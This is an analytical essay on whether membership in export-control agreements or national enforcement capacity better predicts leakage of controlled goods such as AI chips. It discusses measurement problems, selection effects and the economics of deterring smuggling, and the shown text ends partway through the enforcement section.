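# Treaty Membership and National Enforcement as Predictors of Compliance with Export Controls

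## Export controls, the agreements behind them, and how leakage is measured

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology leave the country or go to a listed buyer. States adopt these laws mainly to keep others from developing weapons or military computing. Many of the goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications, so governments have to screen buyers rather than stop the trade altogether.

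Leakage is the quantity of goods that reach banned buyers in breach of export controls. There are three competing explanations for why it varies between countries. The first is membership, meaning whether a state belongs to an international agreement on exports. The second is enforcement capacity, meaning the laws, staff, data, inspections and penalties with which a state can detect and punish illegal exports. The third is that both matter less than exposure (the volume of sought-after goods that a country makes or handles) and willingness (how far its government chooses to use its enforcement capacity).

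### From exporter to end user

An American manufacturer that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a data-centre company abroad starts by checking a control list. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2019) describes such lists as technical parameters and thresholds, which governments choose so that licensing covers the transfers that matter without burdening ordinary trade. The list alone does not require a licence for a chip just under the threshold.

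If the chip is over the threshold and the destination requires a licence, the manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This Commerce Department agency has the main responsibility for reviewing applications and issuing licences for dual-use technology, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) reports that BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85% of them. Applicants waited an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

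After obtaining the licence, the manufacturer or its freight forwarder files a customs declaration listing a tariff code, a value, a consignee and a destination. Customs officers can compare the declaration with the licence and open the box, though at a busy port they open few. They can establish that the goods left as described, but diversion, the sending of goods to a buyer or place other than the one declared, may happen weeks later and in another country. Diversion often involves transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their real destination.

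In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer to confirm that the goods are where, and used as, the buyer declared. BIS has two kinds, pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, 2026). Officials can find out before approving a license whether the data-centre company exists and has any use for the chips, and they can count the chips after delivery. BIS does not always have its own staff to make these visits. In a review of firearms exports, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that staff of the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm carry out some of the checks, without guidance on how to keep this work separate from their potentially conflicting duty to promote trade.

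Catch-all controls cover goods that appear on no list. If the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted item is probably headed for a forbidden use, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter that learns of such a use itself must report it. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* notes that these controls, though flexible, depend heavily on intelligence and on exporters' own diligence. A government with neither cannot enforce them in practice.

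### What the agreements oblige states to do

Two of the agreements are legally binding. One is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under Article III.2, each party undertakes not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards, the inspections and accounting of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty does not define that equipment, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a definition. Their group, the Zangger Committee, decided that its decisions would not be legally binding on its members, according to its own history in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026). Members therefore rely on an informal list to specify the equipment the treaty covers,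 and each puts that list into effect through national law.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) goes further, and it binds every UN member because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the Charter. All states must maintain border controls against illicit trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. They must also control export, transit, transshipment and re-export, check end users, and punish violations, so the duty covers enforcement as well as legislation. The controls must be "appropriate effective" ones, but states largely judge for themselves what that means. The WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* notes that the resolution prescribes no control list. In paragraph 7, the Council recognised that some states lack the legal infrastructure, experience or resources to meet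 these obligations, and states have carried out the resolution to very different degrees.

The other agreements are multilateral export control regimes, informal groups of supplier states that agree on lists of goods to control and leave licensing and enforcement to each member. The four that matter are the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. The last two are the most relevant to what follows. All four decide by consensus. The EU consortium thinks this makes members more likely to carry out a decision, because they all accepted it, but slower to reach one.

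The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 member governments and describes how it works in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Its guidelines are not legally binding, but members commit to applying them through national legislation. The group takes no collective decisions on licences and has no formal secretariat or general budget. Under the members' strongest commitment to each other, a member that refuses a sale of dual-use goods notifies the others, and they are not to approve such a transfer without first consulting it. This makes it harder for the buyer to get the goods from another member. The group added its dual-use list in 1992, after a party to the NPT (Iraq, though the group does not name it) had bought unlisted dual-use items and used them to build listed equipment. It added a catch-all provision in 2004.

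Two features of the NSG make it hard to attribute its members' behaviour to membership. A government that wants to join should already have a legally based export control system in force, so membership partly reflects existing capacity. A state can also declare that it follows the guidelines without joining, and neither the group nor its members take an active part in verifying that declaration.

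The Wassenaar Arrangement requires less of its members. Under its *Initial Elements* (1996, as amended up to 2002), the decision to transfer or deny an item is the "sole responsibility" of each state, and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member can approve a sensitive sale that another has turned down within the last three years and still comply fully, provided it notifies the rest, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60.

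Consensus also gives a veto to states with opposed interests. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* lists Russia as a member of the NSG, the missile regime and Wassenaar, and China as a member of the NSG alone. A control aimed at either country would be hard to pass in a body where that country votes. The paper also describes intermediaries outside the regimes that exploit the gaps.

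The US controls on AI chips rest on a national statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, rather than on a treaty. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) traces them to a rule that BIS published in 2022 and revised with two more in 2023. According to MeriTalk, the October 2022 rule and its updates control listed items and end uses such as Chinese supercomputers, and set licensing requirements for Americans who help to develop advanced semiconductors. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, explains that the United States has turned to small groups of like-minded states, on China as well as on Russia, because consensus in the existing regimes is so difficult.

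Alignment is a government's adoption of a particular control that another state has introduced, whether or not the two belong to the same regime. Governments can introduce and drop such controls quickly. Between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS published and then informally rescinded its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, and published and then paused another rule on the affiliates of listed companies. A partner that had adopted either rule would have had to follow the reversal or keep the control on its own.

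### Four things called compliance

Saying that a state "complies" with export controls may mean that it has passed the law, that it refuses licences for dangerous sales, that its exporters obey, or that few controlled goods reach banned buyers. A state can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Passing a law is the easiest to verify, since anyone can read the statute. It stops nothing at a port where nobody inspects cargo.

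Refusals can also be counted, but they are hard to interpret. The 85% approval rate at BIS could reflect lenient officials or compliant applicants. Exporters seldom apply for sales they know will be refused, and smugglers do not apply at all. Refusal counts also miss buyers who give up after months of waiting, even though the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

Goods can leak even when exporters comply. A manufacturer may classify its chips correctly, obtain every licence and keep perfect records, and the chips may still reach a banned buyer two resales later. A state may also have low leakage without making any effort, because a country that neither makes nor handles the goods has little to leak, even if its laws are bad. Leakage covers only goods that move in breach of a control, so a government can also reduce it by loosening the rule. Once the government licenses the sale, the same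 chips can reach the same buyer without counting as leakage.

Export controls can have goals other than low leakage. Casey distinguishes controls that keep goods from foreign buyers, controls that keep certain sellers from exporting, and controls that signal disapproval of some foreign action. A control meant as a signal can achieve its purpose on the day it is announced. The stated purpose of AI chip controls is to keep computing power from a rival's military, so "compliance" below refers to leakage unless qualified.

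Official accounts sometimes conflate these meanings. In its report for fiscal 2025, BIS wrote that US controls had ensured that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern", and reported that it had processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025. The number of applications measures work done and is no evidence that items were not diverted. Supporting that claim would require a measure of leakage.

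### Why recorded violations mislead

Nobody observes leakage directly, because the people responsible hide it. What governments have is a record of the violations they caught:

recorded violations = actual violations × chance of detection

Suppose one state has 100 violations a year and detects 40% of them, while another has 200 and detects 10%. The first records 40 cases and the second 20. Ranking them by recorded cases makes the second state look more compliant, even though it has twice as many violations.

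The same numbers can describe one state before and after a reform. The state starts with 200 violations and a 10% detection rate, which gives 20 recorded cases. After it hires more inspectors, it has 100 violations and a 40% detection rate, which gives 40 recorded cases. Recorded cases have doubled even though violations have halved. At the new detection rate, violations would have to fall below 50, a drop of more than three quarters, before recorded cases fell below their original level.

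Detection bias skews comparisons of leakage against strong enforcers, because the enforcement capacity being tested also produces the data. This is a more serious problem than random noise, which would only make differences between strong and weak enforcers harder to see. Membership may introduce a milder bias of the same kind. Regime members share information on licence denials and illicit procurement attempts, so joining could raise a state's detection rate and therefore its number of recorded cases.

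End-use checks produce a rate as well as a count. In the State Department's programme for arms exports, fewer than a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. But if officials pick deals that already look suspicious, as would be sensible with few staff, that share is a poor guide to the rest of the trade. Checking a random sample would give a much better estimate, but it would still miss goods that left under a false description.

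*President Trump Signs Law Requiring Annual Report on Export Licenses* (Thompson Hine, 2025) describes an August 2025 law that requires the government to report to Congress each year on licence applications for entities in countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and for other listed entities. The reports must give each decision and the date, place and result of any end-use check. They will provide far more information about refusals and inspections in this part of the trade, but only indirect evidence of leakage.

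### Substitutes for a direct count

Researchers use indirect measures instead. A useful test of each measure is whether its errors depend on the state's enforcement capacity, because that dependence makes the plain count unreliable.

Prosecutions are a poor measure of leakage. A case reaches court only after authorities have detected the violation, gathered evidence that will stand up and decided to charge, and often only if the suspect is within their reach. This can take years. Court records are still the best source on how violators evade controls, since they identify the shell companies, false labels and routes, but the number of cases gives only a minimum for the number of violations.

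Mirror trade statistics are a better measure of leakage. Analysts compare what one country reports as exports with what its partner reports as imports, and look for a hub that suddenly buys far more of a controlled product and sells correspondingly more to the banned destination. Because the figures come from several governments, no single enforcement agency determines them, and they can be used to compare transit countries. However, tariff codes are broader than entries on control lists, so a jump in trade in "processors" may consist largely of uncontrolled ones. Exporters and importers also value the same cargo differently. Servers that a smuggler declares as something else do not appear under the relevant code, and if a destination stops publishing its data, there are no import figures to compare with its partners' reported exports.

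Parts recovered from weapons are the most concrete evidence of leakage available. A Western chip in the wreckage of a missile proves that the chip got there, regardless of customs records, and the Elcano Royal Institute observes that such finds raised doubts about the existing controls. But wreckage is weak evidence of how much is leaking. Investigators see only the weapons that fell where they could collect them, and a part may have left its maker before the control existed. Markings can lead back to the manufacturer and the first distributor, but tracing the part further depends on records kept by others. The method hardly applies to AI chips, because data centres leave no wreckage to examine.

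Analysts can estimate smuggling from the destination country's computing capacity. They estimate how many advanced chips the country has in use, subtract those it bought lawfully or made itself, and treat the remainder as smuggled. Modest errors in these estimates can produce a large error in the remainder. Suppose the country has 1,000,000 chips, give or take 10%, and lawful purchases plus domestic output come to 900,000, give or take 5%. The remainder is 100,000, with an error of about 110,000 if the two estimates are independent. This is one reason why estimates of smuggled AI chips differ so widely. The method measures leakage independently of enforcement, but it gives only a total for the destination country. It does not identify the transit countries that let the chips through, so it cannot by itself show whether treaty membership or enforcement made the difference in those countries.

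None of the four measures is good enough alone. A finding deserves more confidence when measures with unrelated errors agree, for instance when trade data show a surge in shipments through a hub and court cases involve the same route.

### Whose enforcement capacity

"Enforcement capacity" is also ambiguous because a diverted chip passes through at least two jurisdictions. The state that issued the control may have strong capacity while the intermediary state has weak capacity, or the reverse.

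The state that issues an export control licenses and investigates its own exporters and can prosecute them. US rules also cover re-exports and transfers inside a foreign country, so the control still legally applies after a chip goes abroad. In practice, American officials need the host government's consent to operate there. Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate* cites a Senate report's figure of only 11 BIS export control officers for the entire world. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), the bureau had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown a great deal.

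The transit state, unlike the issuing state, has customs officers at the port and the power to seize a container. Suppose the issuing state catches one in ten diverted shipments and the transit state catches none. If the transit state begins to catch four in ten, independently of the issuing state, the total share caught rises from 10% to 46%. But the transit state needs a legal ground to act. If it has not adopted the American control on a chip, the shipment may well be lawful there, and better scanners or training will not give customs officers a reason to stop it.

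## The view that membership in an agreement predicts compliance

A government can commit itself to giving its customs officers the legal grounds they need by joining an international agreement. Supporters of the membership view also expect a member state to leak less than a similar state outside the agreement, because joining changes what its officials know and what its government stands to lose. This causal claim is harder to establish than the fact that members leak less, if they do.

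### How an agreement could reduce leakage

The most basic mechanism is the common control list. Without one, a buyer who cannot get a machine licensed for export from Germany can order it from a country that does not require a licence. A common list also spares small governments the engineering work of deciding which pumps and alloys to control. But a government can copy a list without joining the group that wrote it. In November 2000 China pledged not to help other states develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, which it defined as those able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Huang (2012) notes in *Bridging the gap*, an analysis published by the British government, that these thresholds mirror those of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which had not admitted China. If outsiders copy the list, comparing members with outsiders understates what the regime has achieved.

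Notices of refused licences deal with competition between sellers. A government that refuses a sale loses the revenue, but it keeps the goods from the buyer only if every other supplier refuses too. Suppose three countries make a machine tool, and each would independently refuse a suspicious buyer with probability 0.8. If the buyer tries all three, the chance that they all refuse is 0.8³, or 51%. If the three notify each other and honour the first refusal, the buyer fails whenever the first country it asks refuses, which is 80% of the time. With a fourth supplier outside the group that refuses only 20% of the time, the buyer's chance of failure falls to 16%.

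The rule against undercutting has little value unless the group includes every maker willing to sell. This is why Dutch and Japanese alignment mattered so much to American controls on chipmaking equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's duty to consult comes fairly close to this rule, but Wassenaar's duty to notify does not, because a member may sell first and report afterwards.

Members can also pool intelligence. Five licensing officers in different countries who each see an order for a few high-strength tubes may recognise a centrifuge plant if they compare notes. But some agreements rely on their members for information more than others do. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that the organisation behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) carries out routine and special inspections. The supplier groups have no inspectors, so their members depend on national agencies and on what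 other members choose to report.

Reciprocity matters because a government that restricts exports gives up sales on the understanding that its competitors will do the same. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, models this as a threshold. Each state complies as long as it expects compliance by others to stay above some level, and violates once its estimate falls below that level. He adds that a state may care more about which other states comply than about how many do. That seems right for export controls, because a government whose main competitor is selling centrifuge parts will not be much reassured by the compliance of a hundred states that make none.

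A government that breaks its export control commitments may damage its reputation and get worse terms on trade or defence if its partners find out. Membership can also improve access to trade, since supplier governments may license exports more readily to states whose controls they trust. A member with a large high-technology industry therefore risks losing valuable access if its partners stop trusting it.

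The United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). According to Casey, CoCom kept its operations secret and targeted specific countries, unlike the later regimes. Its members shared a control list and, for the most part, a military alliance and an enemy. Yet Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, companies from two long-standing member states, became notorious in the 1980s for selling advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union.

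*The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) reports that Kongsberg's efforts to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment dated back to the early 1970s and involved French, German, Italian and British toolmakers. When the governments of those four countries investigated, they discovered more offences. A Japanese court fined Toshiba, which had annual revenues of $17 billion, $15,000. The case shows that leakage could continue for more than a decade among close allies. But nobody knows how much the same companies would have sold without CoCom, so the case does not show that CoCom was useless.

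### Why states mostly keep their agreements

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments tend to keep their agreements even without much pressure. The paper presents this as a working assumption, not a finding. Chayes and Chayes write that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general, and that realists cannot prove the opposite claim, that states break their word whenever it benefits them. As an illustration, they ask how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

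They argue in part that governments have too few staff to reassess whether every commitment is still worthwhile, so they follow the existing rule unless something important has changed. An official who wants to violate a treaty also has to persuade everyone else in the ministry. This is plausible for export licensing, because once a regulation includes the common list, a licensing officer applies it to the next application without reconsidering whether the country should belong to the regime.

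Interests also favor compliance, because a state need not sign a treaty that does not suit it. Many agencies bargain over the national position before negotiations begin, and the final text reflects much of what they wanted. Chayes and Chayes also believe that governments feel an obligation to obey the law, and cite as evidence how carefully governments negotiate commitments. They point to the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. However, the survey covers one country, and the count depends on what Keohane found interesting.

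When states do fail to comply, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguous wording, the time that reforms take, or a lack of capacity. Their discussion of capacity applies to export controls. A ban on atmospheric nuclear tests restrains governments, and any government can refrain from testing. But an agreement to cut sulphur emissions works only if each state builds a domestic system that changes what power stations and drivers do. Export controls resemble the sulphur agreement because the state signs but companies do the exporting.

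Chayes and Chayes's own example is awkward for the membership view. Countries that supplied nuclear technology had agreed not to export sensitive items to states without nuclear weapons, and had written the agreement into national law. But after the 1991 war, inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany. Chayes and Chayes remark that the will and ability to control such exports were presumably highest in those countries. Their argument gives good reason to expect members to pass the laws they promised, but much less reason to expect those laws to stop a determined exporter.

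Full compliance also does not guarantee that an agreement achieves anything. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose parties kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. A control list with thresholds set too high would likewise allow many dangerous exports, even if compliance were excellent.

### What the statistical studies measure

The broadest quantitative study of the regimes, *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026), tests whether pairs of countries that both belonged to a regime traded more than other pairs between 1965 and 2010. It uses a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from characteristics such as their size and the distance between them. The study found sizeable increases in trade, comparable to the effect of a preferential trade agreement, although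 the effect varied by regime.

This is good evidence for one of the mechanisms, better trade access. If joining a regime increases a country's trade roughly as much as a trade agreement does, governments have a strong reason to join and to stay in good standing. But the study measures total trade between members, which includes goods such as cars and wheat and does not separate lawful shipments from those that smugglers later divert.

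More trade among members could increase leakage. Suppose a member imports $1 billion of controlled goods a year and 1% of them, worth $10 million, end up with banned buyers. If membership raises those imports by 30% and the share stays the same, leakage rises to $13 million. Membership reduces total leakage only if the share that leaks falls enough to more than offset the growth in trade.

The trade effect is also hard to attribute to the regimes alone. Fan, Handley and Limão's *Supplemental Appendix* lists accession dates for CoCom, the four current regimes and NATO. Of the 17 CoCom members in its table, 15 also joined NATO, so most were allied governments that trusted each other for military reasons. Thirty-three countries have the same Wassenaar date, 1996, when many formerly communist states were opening their economies. A gravity model can account for some of this, but an estimate of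 CoCom's effect on trade between Norway and Italy has to separate it from the Western alliance's other effects.

*Peers and Tiers and US High-Tech Export Controls*, by Sundaram and Richardson, reports a similar pattern in American exports from seven high-tech sectors between 1994 and 2004. The United States sold less than expected to importers it considered a high threat and more than expected to a large "trusted" group. But it also sold more than expected to medium-threat importers, which trust alone would not predict. The groups also reflect perceived threat, which is not the same as regime membership.

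Researchers have tested treaty effects more directly for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for states without nuclear ambitions being more willing to join. Using data on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation regime, Kaplow found strong support for his theory that states become more likely to cheat as evidence of cheating by others accumulates, and more likely to comply as the record improves.

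Both results favour the membership view, but they concern the promise not to build nuclear weapons rather than the promise to control exports. A government can keep the first promise by restraining itself, because a bomb programme is a large state project that ministers know about. To control exports, it has to restrain thousands of companies, some of which will lie to it. An NPT member can therefore keep its promise not to build a bomb while a trading firm on its territory breaks its export control law.

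Kaplow's theory of track records may apply to export controls better than his result does, since suppliers watch what their competitors sell. His caution about monitoring also applies. A supplier group without inspectors could keep a good record, and its members' confidence, only because it detects so few violations. An investigation like the one into Kongsberg could then reduce compliance by exposing those violations, at least until governments tightened enforcement.

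### China's export controls since 1992

China is a useful case because it reversed its policy, joined one of the four supplier regimes and stayed outside the others. Before that, it was a major source of leakage, though not by its own standards. West's 2007 University of Georgia thesis, *Putting Reins on the Dragon*, lists Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan among the buyers of China's unconventional weapons and equipment in the late 1970s and 1980s. Huang cites sales of M-11 missiles to Pakistan and M-9 missiles to Syria, both with related technology, and of DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia. China regarded the missile regime as a discriminatory club of Western states that restricted ballistic missiles, in which China had invested heavily, while they continued to sell combat aircraft.

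China joined the NPT in 1992, the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It also passed the Foreign Trade Law of 1994, which gave the state explicit power to restrict exports, and in 1998 it issued regulations covering 183 dual-use technologies. By the time Huang wrote, China had a licensing system, control lists, end-user certificates, catch-all provisions, customs supervision and penalties. This formal system is what a supporter of the membership view would hope to see.

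The comparison across fields is less favourable. The table gives the position as Huang and West describe it, up to 2012.

| Field | Supplier regime | China's status | Examples of Chinese controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Member since 2004 | Covered in the dual-use index in force from 2010 |
| Missiles | Missile Technology Control Regime | Applied in 2004, not admitted | Regulations and control list, 2002 |
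| Chemicals | Australia Group | Outside | Regulations from 1995, wider lists in 1998 and 2002 |
| Conventional arms | Wassenaar Arrangement | Outside | Regulations from 1997, control list in 2002 |

China wrote controls in all four fields, although it belonged to a regime in only one. According to Huang, its missile rules were in some respects stricter than the missile regime's own guidelines. China adopted its chemical rules as it prepared to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the missile rules were not tied to a treaty. The change also started before 1992. West reports that by 1987 China already required foreign entities with trade interests there to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards.

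Despite these laws, concern remained in 2012 that Chinese defence companies wanted to sell sensitive missile technology, including to Iran and Pakistan. Huang identified consistent nationwide enforcement as the next major challenge and found that members of the Chinese policy elite privately admitted the problem. The government could stop a sale when it chose to. In 2008, for example, after an internal dispute, it cancelled a shipment of conventional arms to Zimbabwe that had attracted international criticism.

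Few of the several explanations for the reform depend on membership. Huang credits international pressure, a growing consensus against this trade and China's concern for its reputation. West sets out nine possible explanations. Some come from realist theory, in which states pursue security. In these explanations, China might have tightened controls to keep military technology from Taiwan or to protect itself from terrorists. Others come from institutionalist theory, in which states cooperate for mutual gain. Here, China might have wanted strategic goods from the advanced democracies or steadier relations with Japan and the United States. In a further group, a state cooperates because it has come to see itself as part of a community of similar states.

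West's own history of the period gives the most support to the desire for foreign technology as an explanation. He writes that in the late 1980s the Chinese government came to see export controls as one of the most effective ways to obtain Western capital and technology. This is the trade-access mechanism again, but it depends on foreign governments noticing better controls, whether or not a regime admits the country. Consistent with this reading, China kept broadening its control lists after members of the missile regime, most notably the United States, blocked its application. Chinese officials reasoned, and evidently told Huang, that they had little to gain from joining Wassenaar because their arms controls already roughly matched its standards.

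### The selection effect

The members that blocked China doubted that it would or could enforce its own laws. They may have been right, but decisions like this make it hard to learn anything from comparing members with non-members. If a regime turns away states with weak enforcement, its members will have stronger enforcement than non-members even if joining improves nobody's behaviour. This is called the selection effect, in which the states that join tend to be those that would comply anyway.

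A small example shows how large the resulting gap can be. Of 200 hypothetical states, 100 are careful and leak 2% of the controlled goods they handle, while the other 100 are careless and leak 10%. Membership does not change either group's rate, but 80 of the careful states join and only 20 of the careless ones do.

| | Leakage rate | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful states | 2% | 80 | 20 |
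| Careless states | 10% | 20 | 80 |
| Average leakage rate | | 3.6% | 8.4% |

On average, members leak less than half as much as non-members, although the agreement has had no effect. Comparing careful members with careful non-members would show this, since both leak 2%. In practice, it is hard to know which states are careful.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) applies the same reasoning to the treaties themselves, replying to Chayes and Chayes and others who shared their optimism. The paper describes an imaginary school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes than before after a cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that the orchestras switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect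 everyone to violate, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties require little.

They call the missing variable depth of cooperation: how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer more to a cheat, so they need heavier punishment. In a simple repeated game, a state that gains *g* from cheating once, and then loses *L* in each of *T* periods of punishment, has no reason to cheat if

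g ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ),

where δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ at 0.95, two periods of punishment deter a gain of up to about 1.85*L*, and permanent punishment deters up to 19*L*. Downs and colleagues work through a tariff example in which each side would charge 100% without a treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the permanent collapse of the agreement can sustain a cut of no more than about 37%, because beyond that point cheating pays too well.

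Wassenaar is a shallow agreement in this sense. Each member is free to approve a sale that another has refused, so members have to give up hardly any business, and a perfect record of compliance would reveal very little. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires more, but it too relies on its members' good opinion of each other, and in the model members will make only modest sacrifices when *L* is small.

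The historical evidence in the paper is suggestive but does not settle the question. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and allowed increases elsewhere, so it was easy to keep and is a weak test. Oil tankers provide a better one. Under the old limits on discharges, tankers released between three and thirty times the legal amount. After 1978 the rules required special ballast tanks instead, and states could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The penalty fell on the private owner rather than on the state, and an inspector could see whether the tanks were there, two conditions that a hidden shipment of chips does not meet.

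Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions in the later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles, which required deep cuts without strong enforcement provisions. They argue that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so the old trend in weapons production was no longer a fair guide to what would have happened without a treaty. That is reasonable, but it shows how much their argument depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

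One of their proposals is to limit membership to states that will rarely need to defect, so that members can agree on and enforce stricter rules. This describes the missile regime's treatment of China quite well. Such a group might reduce leakage among its members, but it would also look more effective than it was, because it would have excluded the likely violators in advance. An excluded supplier is also free to sell what the members refuse to sell, as the machine-tool example showed.

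### How far statistical methods can correct for selection

The best-known attempt to separate the two effects concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement, under which a state undertakes not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that accepted this obligation tended to keep it, and she attributed part of their behaviour to the legal commitment. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the question with a model that allows for unobserved reasons for signing. She concluded that those reasons explained much of the compliance and that the commitment itself had little independent effect.

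A selection model of this kind estimates two equations together, one for whether a state joins and one for whether it complies. If states that join unexpectedly, given their observed characteristics, also comply unexpectedly well, researchers infer that a hidden factor drives both. This inference is only as good as the assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed. It is much more secure if some variable affects compliance only through its effect on joining, but such variables are rare.

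In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that selection was a real problem but rejected von Stein's conclusion. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect. They also criticised her estimator for its strong distributional assumptions and its statistical inconsistency, meaning that it need not approach the right answer even with unlimited data. They used matching, which compares signatories with non-signatories that resemble them on observed characteristics, and found a statistically significant treaty effect close in size to Simmons's original estimate.

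Neither side won outright, because each method is weak where the other is strong. Matching needs fewer assumptions about the form of the relationship, but it can balance only recorded variables. In the example with 200 states, suppose that careful and careless states have the same income, trade and number of customs officers, and differ only in how much their governments care. Matching would pair careful members with careless non-members and attribute nearly all of the 4.8-percentage-point gap to the agreement. A selection model might detect the hidden difference, or it might produce a false one from a mistaken assumption.

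In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, Lupu (2013) tried to account for one of the hidden factors by estimating states' preferences over treaties and combining these estimates with matching on their probability of joining. This comes closer to comparing states that were equally inclined to join. But a government inclined to join treaties may still be unwilling to enforce export controls, for example by fining its own exporters.

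The effect of membership is further obscured in the supplier regimes because most large makers of advanced equipment are already members, leaving few comparable outsiders to match with Germany or Japan. If a government builds a control system in order to qualify for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the prospect of membership has caused the improvement. But a comparison that starts on the day of accession treats that improvement as something the state would have had anyway, so correcting for selection can remove part of the real effect. Even a better estimator would need a measure of leakage as its outcome, which neither the trade study nor the research on treaties has.

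Whether selection matters depends on how membership is used. An exporter deciding which of two unfamiliar countries deserves closer scrutiny can use membership as a clue even if the agreement changes nothing, because members in the example still leak 3.6%, compared with 8.4% for non-members. But a diplomat who persuaded a careless state to join would not lower its leakage from 10% to the members' average.

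## The view that national enforcement capacity predicts compliance

Supporters of the enforcement view think that customs officers, investigators and judges determine how many controlled goods are exported illegally. Joining an agreement does not by itself give a state with lax enforcement more of these officials. Agreements bind governments, but companies and traffickers do the exporting, and a company that ignores its own country's law is unlikely to worry about that country's promises to other governments.

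Only national authorities can stop such a company, because the supplier regimes have no licensing officers, customs officers, investigators or courts. National authorities can refuse the sale, open the crate, seize the company's emails and imprison its director.

If this view is right, members with the same obligations but differently capable agencies should leak different amounts, and a non-member with good agencies should leak about as little as a well-run member. Enforcement could also reduce leakage by much more than the amount seized. If customs officers catch 20% of smuggled shipments and smugglers keep trying, the other 80% get through. But if a 20% chance of punishment makes smuggling unprofitable, smugglers who care about money will give up, and leakage will fall much further.

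### When smuggling stops paying

Let *g* be a smuggler's profit on a shipment that gets through, *F* the penalty for a smuggler who is caught, and *p* the chance of punishment. On average, smuggling pays if

(1 − p)g > pF.

The left side is the profit multiplied by the chance of escaping, and the right side is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Smuggling therefore stops paying when the chance of punishment reaches

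p = g/(g + F).

Suppose a trader buys $1 million of chips and resells them to a banned buyer for $1.5 million, a 50% markup. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum, which was originally $300,000 and rises with inflation. If the transaction is worth $1 million, *F* is $2 million and the required chance of punishment is 0.5/2.5, or 20%. A penalty of four times the value, an idea raised at a congressional hearing in February 2026, would reduce this to 0.5/4.5, or about 11%.

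The table shows the chance of punishment needed at different markups.

| Markup | Penalty of twice the value | Penalty of four times the value |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 33% | 20% |

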